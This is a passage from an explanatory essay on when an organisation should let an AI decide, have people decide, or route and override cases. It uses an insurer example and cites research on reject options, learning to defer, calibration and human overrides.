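| Two-thirds | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
| Nine-tenths | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Even advice from a weak AI helps when less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the human's. With more overlap, a weak AI's advice does harm, and advice is worth giving only within a narrow range of AI precision or not at all. If people's habits stay the same as the AI improves, the best default eventually becomes the AI alone.

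This last result holds only if people misuse the advice. Someone who knew the overlap and allowed for it would never do worse than either the AI or themselves alone. Training, or a screen that separates new evidence from what is already in the file, could make advice worth giving for longer.

The model is consistent with the losses in experiments where the AI was better alone, but it covers only one kind of mistake. It leaves out, for example, reviewers who stop forming their own view once they see the AI's answer. Amin and colleagues also leave measuring overlap in real work to future research. A manager can still judge it roughly by listing what handlers consult that the AI does not. The AI's advice is more likely to add to what handlers know if they phone the hospital about unusual claims. If the handlers and the AI read only the claim form, the insurer may do better to choose one of them.

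A better AI is also a reason to repeat the comparison. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that, in classification, a more capable AI can make the human-AI team less accurate.

### Why past records mislead

Defaults are hard to compare using past results because earlier decisions determine which results were observed. For example, a lender finds out whether applicants would have repaid only if it lent them money. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

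The insurer has it too, because it usually learns of a wrong refusal only when the claimant appeals. Suppose one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, and the insurer eventually discovers every wrong payment. The unusual claims from the cost table would then produce these records:

| Default | Actual errors | Wrong payments on record | Wrong refusals on record | Errors on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
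| AI | 350 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Staff | 120 | 100 | 2 | 102 |

The AI makes almost three times as many errors, but it looks better in the records because most of its errors are refusals, and the insurer rarely hears that a refusal was wrong.

Testing a new AI on old staff decisions can introduce the opposite bias. If a handler wrongly refused a claim and the claimant never appealed, the refusal counts as correct in the record, and an AI that would have paid the claim appears wrong. The lack of appeals also makes it hard for handlers to learn, since nobody tells them about most of their wrong refusals. The feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend would have to come from another source.

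Once an organisation has people decide with AI advice, it no longer sees what the person or the AI would have decided alone. Khosravi and Huo propose replaying a random selection of cases with only the person or only the AI. A statistical model predicts the missing results for all cases, and they use the replays to correct its errors. If each case has a one-in-five chance of being replayed, each correction counts five times to account for the cases that were not replayed.

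Their method spends more of the budget on replays that are cheap, on results that are hard to predict, and on whichever comparison is harder to settle. In simulations where people with AI were better than both alternatives, but one comparison was much closer than the other, it established this in 77.1% of runs, compared with 65.1% for a standard method. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the new method did worse, at 39.1% compared with 44.4%.

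A replay shows what staff or the AI would have decided, but not who was right. To find that out, the insurer needs to draw a random audit sample of claims, including refused ones, and have someone independently establish the correct answer for each. A lender may have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses, to learn whether they repay.

### Setting defaults from the features of a task

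An organisation with no results yet may use a framework that derives the default from features of the task. Many of these features correspond to parts of the cost comparison. Consequence is the harm an error causes. Reversibility reduces that harm if someone notices the error in time to undo it. Verifiability makes review easier and more likely to catch mistakes.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, lists verifiability and reversibility among eleven characteristics of a task. It argues that a delegator can delegate a mathematical proof without trusting whoever writes it, because the proof is easy to check, whereas open-ended research requires either trust or expensive oversight. Actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, call for stricter limits than drafting an email.

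Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, turns such features into a decision matrix for teams that use AI in their projects. The team rates how well structured the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done this type of task before. The matrix then gives a level of autonomy:

| Structure, verifiability and AI's record | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
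|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| High, high, established | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| High, medium, established | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | 2 | 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | 1 | 1 | No AI |
| AI unproven on this task | 1 (pilot) | 1 (pilot) | No AI |

At level 1, a person does the work with the AI's help. At level 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it. At level 3, people check only a sample. At level 4, the AI works alone within set limits, people handle the exceptions, and the work is audited periodically. An AI starts as unproven on every new type of task, whatever its general ability, and its rating can improve only through its results at lower levels.

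The insurer's routine claims are well structured and take some effort to verify, the AI has an established record, and an error has medium consequences. The matrix puts these claims at level 2, so a person would review every one. Yet the AI errs on 5% of them and staff on 12%. Review would be worthwhile only if handlers could find enough of the AI's mistakes without overturning too many of its correct answers. The matrix doesn't reveal this problem because it leaves out how well people do the task and what their time costs.

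Bara draws on established research on automation and quality control, but acknowledges the lack of a full empirical evaluation. The numerical thresholds are estimates that still need calibration, and the worked example describes an invented software team. The matrix is a reasonable list of things to consider before any data exist, but there is no evidence yet that its levels lead to fewer or less serious errors.

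Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, use risk and complexity to choose the default instead. Simple, low-risk tasks go to the AI, while in complex, high-risk ones a person leads and the AI criticises their reasoning. They base this on earlier studies, including the 2024 meta-analysis. Their conclusion that people working entirely without AI is never justified goes too far. They also cite research which found that doctors should sometimes avoid AI altogether for intermediate-risk patients, and both Bara's matrix and the overlap model allow for tasks without AI.

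### Which tasks people want to delegate

Surveys of preferences rank tasks differently. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task. They most often chose to have a person lead and the AI assist. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI and had no statistically significant correlation with the riskiness of the task. The results for individual tasks are unreliable because each task received only about ten responses, five for each of two versions of the survey, and respondents showed little agreement.

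AI has changed a lot since then, but people still prefer to keep a human involved. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health care or professional work. Many wanted the AI to do much of a task while they kept some involvement or the final say. Those who thought automating an activity would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation. Wheeler and colleagues also cite an audit of 844 work tasks. For nearly half of those tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

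The arrangement people like best, with a person in charge and an AI helping, therefore often does worse than the AI alone in experiments on decisions. The preference can still be reasonable, since someone may want to write their own letters even if an AI writes better ones, and an error count leaves out that benefit. But preferring to be in charge doesn't show that the person will catch the AI's mistakes.

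These surveys also don't show what claimants want. Respondents answered questions about tasks they would do themselves or ask someone else to do for them. A claimant doesn't choose how the insurer decides a claim, and bears much of the loss if the insurer wrongly refuses it.

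## Sending single cases to a person according to the AI's confidence

After setting the defaults, the insurer can still send staff the routine claims its AI is least sure about. This requires a confidence threshold, and the standard way of choosing one is almost seventy years old.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow asked when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to answer, in work that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to 1957. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining. Under Chow's rule, the machine gives its most probable answer only if that answer's probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the probability must be above 80%. Knowing that it is above 80% is enough, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

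*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) applies the rule to sorting legal cases by comparing costs. The AI should decide a case if the chance that it is wrong, times the cost of an error, is less than the cost of a review. If an error costs an insurer $200 and a review costs $20, the AI should decide every claim where its chance of error is below 10%.

That calculation leaves out staff errors. Staff get 12% of claims wrong, so giving them a claim costs $20 for the review plus an expected $24 in errors. The threshold should therefore be 22% (44 divided by 200). With a threshold of 10%, the insurer would incur an expected cost of $44 on each claim between 10% and 22% to avoid an expected loss of only $20 to $44.

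To use Chow's rule, an organisation needs past cases with known correct answers so that it can check the AI's probabilities. It doesn't need a record of how people did on each case. If the probabilities are right, the organisation can also predict how many errors the AI would still make at any threshold, without checking more answers. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), showed how to calculate the machine's error rate from the share of cases it declines at each threshold.

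The probabilities are often wrong. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when they are very inaccurate. Many organisations now use language models, which can be prompted for a confidence level, but the quality of these levels varies. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than they would have by guessing and reporting a suitably low confidence.

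When a model understates its confidence, people review more cases than they need to. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested a language model that worked out from medical records which courses of treatment patients had received. Judging by the model's stated confidence, reviewers would have had to check 84% of the patients before the error rate among the unreviewed answers fell below 5%. The actual error rate fell below 5% once they had checked 63%. A calibrated confidence measure closely matched the actual error rate. An organisation with enough audited cases can often make this correction itself by replacing each stated confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were correct.

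### Learning to defer

Using the staff's average error rate of 12% for every claim is crude, because staff may be almost always right about one claim the AI is uncertain about and little better than guessing about another. Learning to defer means training a system to estimate both the AI's and the person's chance of being right on each case, and to choose which of them should decide it. Madras and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then derived a training method that provably leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

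If all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the best rule is to hand over a case when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right. Suppose the AI is 70% confident about each of two claims. Staff are right on 60% of claims like the first, which has a nearly illegible invoice, and on 95% of claims like the second, which depends on a hospital's billing rules that they know well. Chow's rule treats the two claims alike, while learning to defer leaves the first to the AI and sends the second to staff. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expected loss from handing over a claim is the same for every claim.

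Mozannar and Sontag's method adds one output, "hand over", to the model's possible answers. During training, the model gets credit for the correct answer in every case, and also for handing over if the person got the case right. The model therefore learns the task and the person's weaknesses at the same time.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the AI on its own, estimating the staff's accuracy separately, and comparing the two can fail when the AI is a simple model. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A classifier that can only separate answers with a straight line does poorly on both groups when it is fitted to both. Trained together with the handover rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and do well on the smaller one. The best delegate in the earlier insurance example gave up accuracy on planned treatment for the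 same reason.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that an AI that has learned to neglect the cases meant for staff will do badly on them when staff are away and it has to decide. They train the AI and the model of the staff separately, which gives up some specialisation but makes the AI a better fallback.

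Learning to defer requires three facts about each training case: its features, the correct answer and the person's decision. For teams, earlier methods needed every member's decision on every case, which few organisations have. The method by Alves and colleagues needs only one person's decision per case, which is what a claims department normally records. It estimates each analyst's chance of being right, weighs false positives and false negatives by cost, and assigns cases within each analyst's capacity. In simulated fraud detection, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. However, the nine analysts in each team were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how well the system would predict when real analysts are right.

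A limit on staff time also changes which claims to send. If the insurer's staff can review only 500 routine claims a year, they should get the 500 where a review saves the most money, which may not be the 500 the AI is least sure about.

The correct answers are harder to get than the decisions, because the selective labels problem means they would have to come from an audit sample. The staff's behaviour may also change. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists newer methods that handle people who were absent from the training data or conditions that change over time. But the analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) still assumes that the mix of cases stays fixed and leaves out changes in how experts behave. Routing can cause such changes, because people may work differently once they know which cases reach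 them and what the AI predicted.

### Measuring how people respond to the AI's confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) builds this response into the rule. Participants judged whether statements were true or false. Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly.

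An AI that decides alone answers "true" if *x* is above 0.5 and "false" if it is below, so it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). At *x* = 0.2, it answers "false" and is right 80% of the time. The AI should decide the cases where *V*(*x*) is below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and a person should decide the rest.

Someone who used the AI's probability perfectly would never fall below that line, since they could always copy the AI's answer. Automation therefore raises accuracy only where people use the AI's information badly. The rule works whatever the reason, so the designer doesn't have to find out whether people are stubborn, lazy or confused.

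The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on how the AI arrived at it. If this holds, an organisation can measure *V* once and predict the results of many policies without trying each one.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. GPT-4o had no internet access, but the participants did, and every statement came with a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and they improved their chance of winning $20 if their own probabilities were accurate.

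Participants got 73.5% right, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%. But they did better on some statements and worse on others, as the estimates at three probabilities show:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who see it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when its predicted probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that band. At 0.5, where the AI did no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. The best policy was therefore to have people decide the cases inside the band and the AI decide the rest.

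The second stage, in September 2024, tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy. The table adds full automation for comparison:

| Policy | Accuracy predicted from stage one | Accuracy in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
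| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and people who had the AI's advice by 2.6 points, and both differences were statistically significant. If an organisation must have people decide every case, giving them the AI's advice is well worthwhile, and three coarse levels seem to work as well as exact figures.

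The predictions were close, which is good evidence for the method, on this task at least. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also easier for people. That slightly violates the assumption, which matters for what happens with a better AI.

### Why seeing the AI's probability hardly helped

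When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The remaining probabilities lay between about a third and two-thirds, and seeing a probability of 0.45 or 0.6 gives someone little reason to change their mind. *V* was nearly flat across this range, so people who saw the exact probability did little better than people who knew only that 57% of the statements sent to them were true.

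Most of the AI's useful information was in its confident answers, which the policy already used by accepting them as final. To test whether further improvement was possible, Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical model that combined the AI's probability with each person's own. It reached 75.3%, only 0.4 points above the best policy in the experiment.

Leaving the probability out also saved time. People spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement when they saw the probability and 16 when they did not, counting statements the AI decided as zero seconds. Part of the saving came from letting the AI decide a slightly wider range of cases. An insurer in the same position could skip building a screen that shows handlers the AI's probability for uncertain claims. The result may not apply to tasks where the AI can point to something a person would miss, because these participants saw only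 a number.

People made less effort when the AI seemed more confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 0.5. People who saw the AI's probability clicked the search link on 37% of statements, compared with 42% for people who worked without the AI. The reduced effort did little damage overall. The clearest effect was on statements to which the AI gave a probability below 0.25, where the chance that people's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

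Overconfidence did more harm than neglect of the AI. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that perfect use of the available information would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have achieved 1.7 points of that, and correcting their neglect of the AI only 0.1. By contrast, an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and others found that professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in themselves. Training staff to trust the AI more might therefore suit radiologists but fail to address overconfidence in amateurs.

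A designer could instead exaggerate the AI's probabilities to make people follow them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would give 74.7% accuracy if people took the probabilities at face value. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated probabilities.

People also adjust to the mix of cases they receive, which is a problem for rules trained on old decisions. Suppose the AI decides only the statements it rates as probably true, with *x* above 0.58, and people judge the rest without seeing *x*. If people did as well on those remaining statements as they did when they judged every statement, they would get 61.2% right. The *V* curve predicts 65.3%, because people who know that the likely true statements have been removed will answer "false" more often. The second stage did not test this policy, but the gap is larger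 than most of the differences between the policies it did test.

### The same rule with a better AI

*V* describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could replace GPT-4o with a newer model and recalculate the policy without running another experiment. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web search. They tested it on 5,000 of the statements, and it got 86.4% right.

The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9% with the newer model, and the predicted gain over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. (The 2.3 is a prediction for these 5,000 statements, so it differs from the 1.6 in the second stage.) People would have to judge about 35 statements for each additional correct answer, up from about 20 with GPT-4o. Most of the statements still going to people lie near the edges of the band, where people are barely better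 than the AI.

On the same 5,000 statements, the *V* curve predicts that having people decide every case with the AI's advice would have been slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, this approach would give 83.0% accuracy, more than three points below the AI alone.

Even the gain of 0.4 points is doubtful, because the calculation assumes that people do as well on statements to which GPT-5.6 Sol gives 0.5 as they did on those to which GPT-4o gave 0.5. GPT-4o couldn't look anything up, and many statements it was unsure about would have been easy for someone with Google. A statement that a stronger model still can't settle after a web search is probably hard for a person too. If so, people would add less than 0.4 points, and perhaps nothing.

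Some of the database's labels are also doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database and found the database wrong or ambiguous in 12. They had earlier checked 50 random statements and found three with the wrong label and three that nobody could settle from the evidence. They conclude that few labels are wrong, but six doubtful labels in 50 is 12%, nearly as high as the model's measured error rate of 13.6%. With this many doubtful labels, nobody can measure a difference of 0.4 points with much confidence. Wrong labels also pull the calibrated probabilities towards 0.5, so some statements may have fallen in the band because of mistakes in the database.

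The participants were members of the public working for small bonuses, and the curve dates from 2024. Experts would have a different curve, and people's skill may have changed since. An insurer would need to measure *V* for its own staff, which takes a lot of audited claims. Agarwal and colleagues had 45,030 judgements in the first stage alone. If the insurer spread 500 audited claims evenly over five levels of confidence, and staff got about 70% right, each estimate would have a margin of error of about nine points. That is larger than the gaps between people and the AI in the first table above, which were between two and seven points.

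### How two calibrated deciders can do worse together

Calibration does not let the insurer safely skip this measurement. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that even if the AI and the handler both know how sure they should be, the insurer cannot safely let the AI decide when it is confident and the handler decide when it is not.

Suppose the AI and a handler each give a probability that a claim is valid, for 150 claims, and pay the claim if the probability is above 50%:

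| Claims | AI's probability | Handler's probability | Actually valid | AI right | Handler right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 25 | 80% | 40% | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 25 | 40% | 80% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 150 | | | 110 | 115 | 115 |

The AI and the handler are both perfectly calibrated. Each rates 125 claims as 80% likely to be valid, of which 100 are valid, and 25 claims as 40% likely to be valid, of which 10 are valid.

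Suppose the AI decides whenever it is at least 70% sure of its answer, and the handler decides otherwise. The AI pays every claim in the first two rows and gets 100 right. In the third row it is only 60% sure that the claims are invalid, so the handler decides them, pays them all and gets 10 right. Together they get 110 right, five fewer than either would alone. Following whichever of them is more confident gives the same result.

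But 80% is an average over all the claims to which the AI gives that figure, including the 25 where the handler disagrees. Only 40% of those 25 are valid. Calibration shows the insurer how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, but not how often it is right when the handler disagrees.

The theorem extends this to every fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. If such a rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the *less* accurate party, it must always follow the same party. The only exception is when the other party is completely certain, at 0% or 100% and not merely 99%, because a calibrated party is never wrong when certain.

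Peng and colleagues start their proof with any rule that sometimes goes against the AI and sometimes against the person. For a combination of probabilities where the rule goes against the AI, they construct a set of cases in which the rule does worse than the AI and no better than the person, while both the AI and the person stay calibrated. They then construct a second set with the roles reversed. On the two sets combined, the rule does worse than both the AI and the person.

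This result shows that a bad case exists for every such rule. It doesn't show how common bad cases are, and switching worked well enough in the fact-checking experiment. The result also depends on measuring performance by the number of errors. If the insurer instead scored probabilities by their squared distance from the truth, averaging the two parties' probabilities would never do worse than the less accurate party.

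The theorem does not cover rules based on a record of the AI's probability, the person's decision and the correct answer for the same past cases. In the example, such a record would show that the handler is right on 105 (84%) of the 125 claims to which the AI gives 80%, but on only 40% of the 25 claims where the AI is less sure. A rule based on this record would send the handler the claims about which the AI is *more* confident, leave the others to the AI, and get 120 right. No threshold of the usual kind could divide the claims this way, because such thresholds always hand over the least confident claims first.

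Learning to defer uses data of this kind, as does *V*, which records how often people are right at each level of the AI's confidence. A vendor's calibration report and a file of staff error rates would not be enough, even together, because each covers only the AI or only the staff. Peng and colleagues note that combining judgements is also safer when they are independent, as in a jury vote, but an organisation generally can't ensure that its staff and its AI judge independently.

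Sometimes the joint data will show that there is nothing to gain from combining human and AI answers. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that once human and AI errors are correlated beyond a certain point, no way of combining their answers beats the better of the two. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that, on a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models do not naturally meet the conditions for a gain, and that prompting them to make different mistakes from people has little effect.

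### Confident errors and private facts

If people review only the answers below a confidence threshold, they miss any errors above it. In a financial example in *Pinocchio* (2026), reviewing the half of a language model's answers with the lowest confidence scores caught 83% of its errors and missed the other 17%, which had higher scores.

Even if 83% of an AI's errors fall in the less confident half of its predictions, sending that half to people can increase the number of errors. The insurer's AI makes 450 errors on 9,000 routine claims. At 83%, about 374 of those errors would be in the 4,500 claims where it was less confident, an error rate of 8.3%. Staff who took over these claims and got 12% wrong would make 540 errors.

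Total errors would rise from 450 to more than 600, so the insurer should send staff only a much smaller group of very uncertain claims.

Models differ widely in how many of their errors come with high confidence. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse various requests and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 gave the top rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better calibrated. It gave the top rating to 85.4% of all its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. Both models are now old, and predicting one's own refusals is an unusual task, but an organisation can run the same check on any model before relying on its confidence.

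Some confident errors come from unfamiliar cases. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the evidence supports more than one answer, from novel cases, where the AI had little or no similar training data. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of ambiguity. But an AI can assign a high probability to its prediction for a case unlike anything in its training data, so the insurer also needs a test for unfamiliar claims, such as a check for treatment codes that are absent from that data.

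The AI's confidence also can't reflect facts that only the person knows. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a routing system minimises errors only if it can distinguish cases where the person is better from cases where the AI is better. The more the person's accuracy varies from case to case, the more information the system needs about what the person knows. In the extreme, it would have enough information to make the person unnecessary.

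Suppose the routing system can't distinguish between the claims in a group, and the AI gets 80% of them right. A handler gets 95% right when they know the clinic from earlier dealings, which happens in 40% of these claims, and 60% right otherwise. The handler's average is 74%, so the system gets the most claims right by leaving the whole group to the AI. If it could send the handler only the claims from clinics they know, accuracy would rise from 80% to 86%. The insurer could start recording which clinics each handler knows. For facts that nobody has recorded, it has to rely on the handler to notice the claim and override the AI.

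## Deciding who may override the AI, and on what grounds

A handler who knows the clinic behind a claim, when the AI does not, is in the same position as the observer in Paul Meehl's broken-leg case. Meehl, a psychologist, compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer should disregard the formula, because the broken leg will keep the man at home and such injuries are too rare for the formula to include.

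The case shows that someone who predicts worse than a formula on average can still be right to overrule it, but not how often they will be right. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later gave the standard reply, quoted on the website CogSci Summaries: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'."

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies that compared people's predictions of health or behaviour with a formula's. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, about equal in another 64, and clearly worse in eight. Most of the studies gave people everything the formula used and more, so they could have noticed broken legs. In one 1943 study, college counsellors read interview notes, extra test results and an eight-page personal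 record, then met each student before predicting their grades. An equation that used only an aptitude test and high-school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

These studies don't settle how much freedom an insurer should give its staff. They compared people's own predictions with the formula's, whereas a handler could accept the AI's answer on most claims and override it on a few. The formulas were also simple. An AI that reads the whole file will pick up many broken legs, leaving fewer for the handler to find.

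### How accurate overrides have to be

Letting staff override the AI reduces errors only if they can tell its wrong answers from its right ones well enough. The economist Ronald Heiner made this point more generally in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), arguing that people who can't reliably recognise exceptions do better to follow a rule.

Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *r* the chance that a handler overrides a wrong answer, and *w* the chance that they override a right one. Correcting an error gains *g*, and spoiling a right answer loses *l*. On an average claim, overrides gain *p* × *r* × *g* and lose (1 − *p*) × *w* × *l*. The gain is larger when:

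*r*/*w* > (*l*/*g*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

If the AI errs on 8% of claims and both kinds of mistake matter equally, the right-hand side is 0.92 divided by 0.08, or 11.5, so handlers must be more than 11.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

Suppose the AI decides all 10,000 claims and makes 800 errors before anyone intervenes. The table shows three patterns of overrides:

| Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | *r* | *w* | *r*/*w* | Total errors |
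|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 240 | 360 | 30% | 3.9% | 7.7 | 920 |
| 600 | 360 | 240 | 45% | 2.6% | 17.3 | 680 |
| 60 | 57 | 3 | 7.1% | 0.03% | 218.5 | 746 |

The handlers in the first row are skilled, since they are almost eight times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. They still add 120 errors because the AI gives 11.5 right answers for every wrong one.

A manager can check the condition without estimating *r* and *w*, because it holds exactly when the share of overrides that correct an error exceeds *l*/(*l* + *g*), which is one half when the stakes are equal. The share is 40% in the first row and 60% in the second. This check works for yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. If handlers also set the amount to pay, they may replace one wrong answer with another, so the overrides do less good.

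These totals leave out the time handlers spend looking for errors. If handlers read all 10,000 claims at $20 each, avoiding the 120 errors in the second row costs about $1,670 per error. It is much cheaper to let handlers override the AI only when something else brings a claim to their attention, such as a routing rule or a phone call from the claimant.

If the AI were 99% accurate, the ratio would have to exceed 99. Handlers with the same *r* and *w* as in the second row would correct 45 of the AI's 100 errors but spoil about 258 of its 9,900 right answers, leaving 313 errors. Handlers like those in the third row would still cut errors, but only from 100 to about 96. In practice *r* and *w* would change too, because a better AI makes different mistakes and people may trust it more. Even so, a useful override policy could easily become harmful if an organisation upgrades its AI without changing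 the policy.

The threshold for overriding the AI also depends on its answer. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 95.6% of its approvals but only 60% of its refusals. With equal stakes, the ratio must exceed 21.5 to justify overriding an approval but only 1.5 to justify overriding a refusal. The insurer could therefore give handlers much more freedom to pay claims the AI refused than to refuse claims it approved.

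Unequal stakes move the bar. Suppose, as before, that a wrong payment costs $4,000 and a wrong refusal costs $2,000 when the insurer counts the claimant's loss. Paying a refused claim risks $4,000 to gain $2,000, so the bar doubles to 3. If the insurer counts only its own $500 loss from a wrong refusal, the bar is 12. The manager or a regulator should decide in advance whose losses count, because handlers who each decided for themselves would treat identical claims differently.

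The condition treats each case separately, which is reasonable for insurance claims but not for every decision. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a series of decisions, as in a course of treatment. It shows that even rare departures from an algorithm's plan can produce far worse results than either following the plan or keeping to the person's usual practice.

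### Following a rule without reweighing each case

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a reason for not reconsidering each case at all. He argued that people should normally accept an authority if following it helps them act on the reasons that apply to them better than judging those reasons themselves. The authority has already weighed those reasons, so its instruction replaces them, which Raz called pre-emption. Someone who weighs the instruction alongside those reasons counts the same reasons twice, and someone who obeys only when they agree gets no benefit from the authority.

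If the insurer's handlers judge every claim themselves and follow the AI only when they agree with it, they will make the same 1,200 errors they would have made without it, instead of the AI's 800. The track-record argument, which Lange rejects, applies the same reasoning to beliefs. Raz was writing about people and institutions that give instructions, and an AI that only predicts gives none. So for the insurer, the authority is better understood as the manager's rule that handlers should follow the AI on routine claims.

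One obvious objection is that people should still catch clear mistakes. Raz replied by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, the total may be off by thousands and nobody can tell without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, even if the error is tiny. Raz took no position on whether an authority's clearly mistaken instructions are binding, but he pointed out that an exception for them would be consistent with pre-emption, because people can spot a clear mistake without going back over the reasoning.

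For the insurer, the AI would be making a clear mistake if it read an invoice for $1,240 as $124,000. A handler can compare the two figures without deciding whether the treatment was necessary. Overrides of this kind can produce the pattern in the third row of the table, where handlers correct few of the AI's errors but are almost always right when they intervene. The AI may also be badly wrong about whether the treatment was necessary, but the handler can find that out only by judging the claim again.

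When people strongly disagree with an AI's prediction, they can feel that it is clearly mistaken. Participants in the fact-checking experiment, for example, were often wrong when they felt certain. I think an organisation should therefore define clear mistakes by the evidence a handler can point to, not by how sure the handler feels. A broken leg counts as such evidence because other people can see the plaster cast.

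### What happened when people overrode algorithms

Field studies have mostly found that people override too much. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The firms mainly wanted people who would stay, because the median worker left after 99 days. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft, reports that relying on the test raised the average time people stayed by about 15%.

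Hoffman, Kahn and Li counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a lower test rating over one with a higher rating. Among 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the researchers allowed for the ratings of the applicants available. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. The managers also don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, because exceptions weren't linked with higher output in the firms that measured output per hour.

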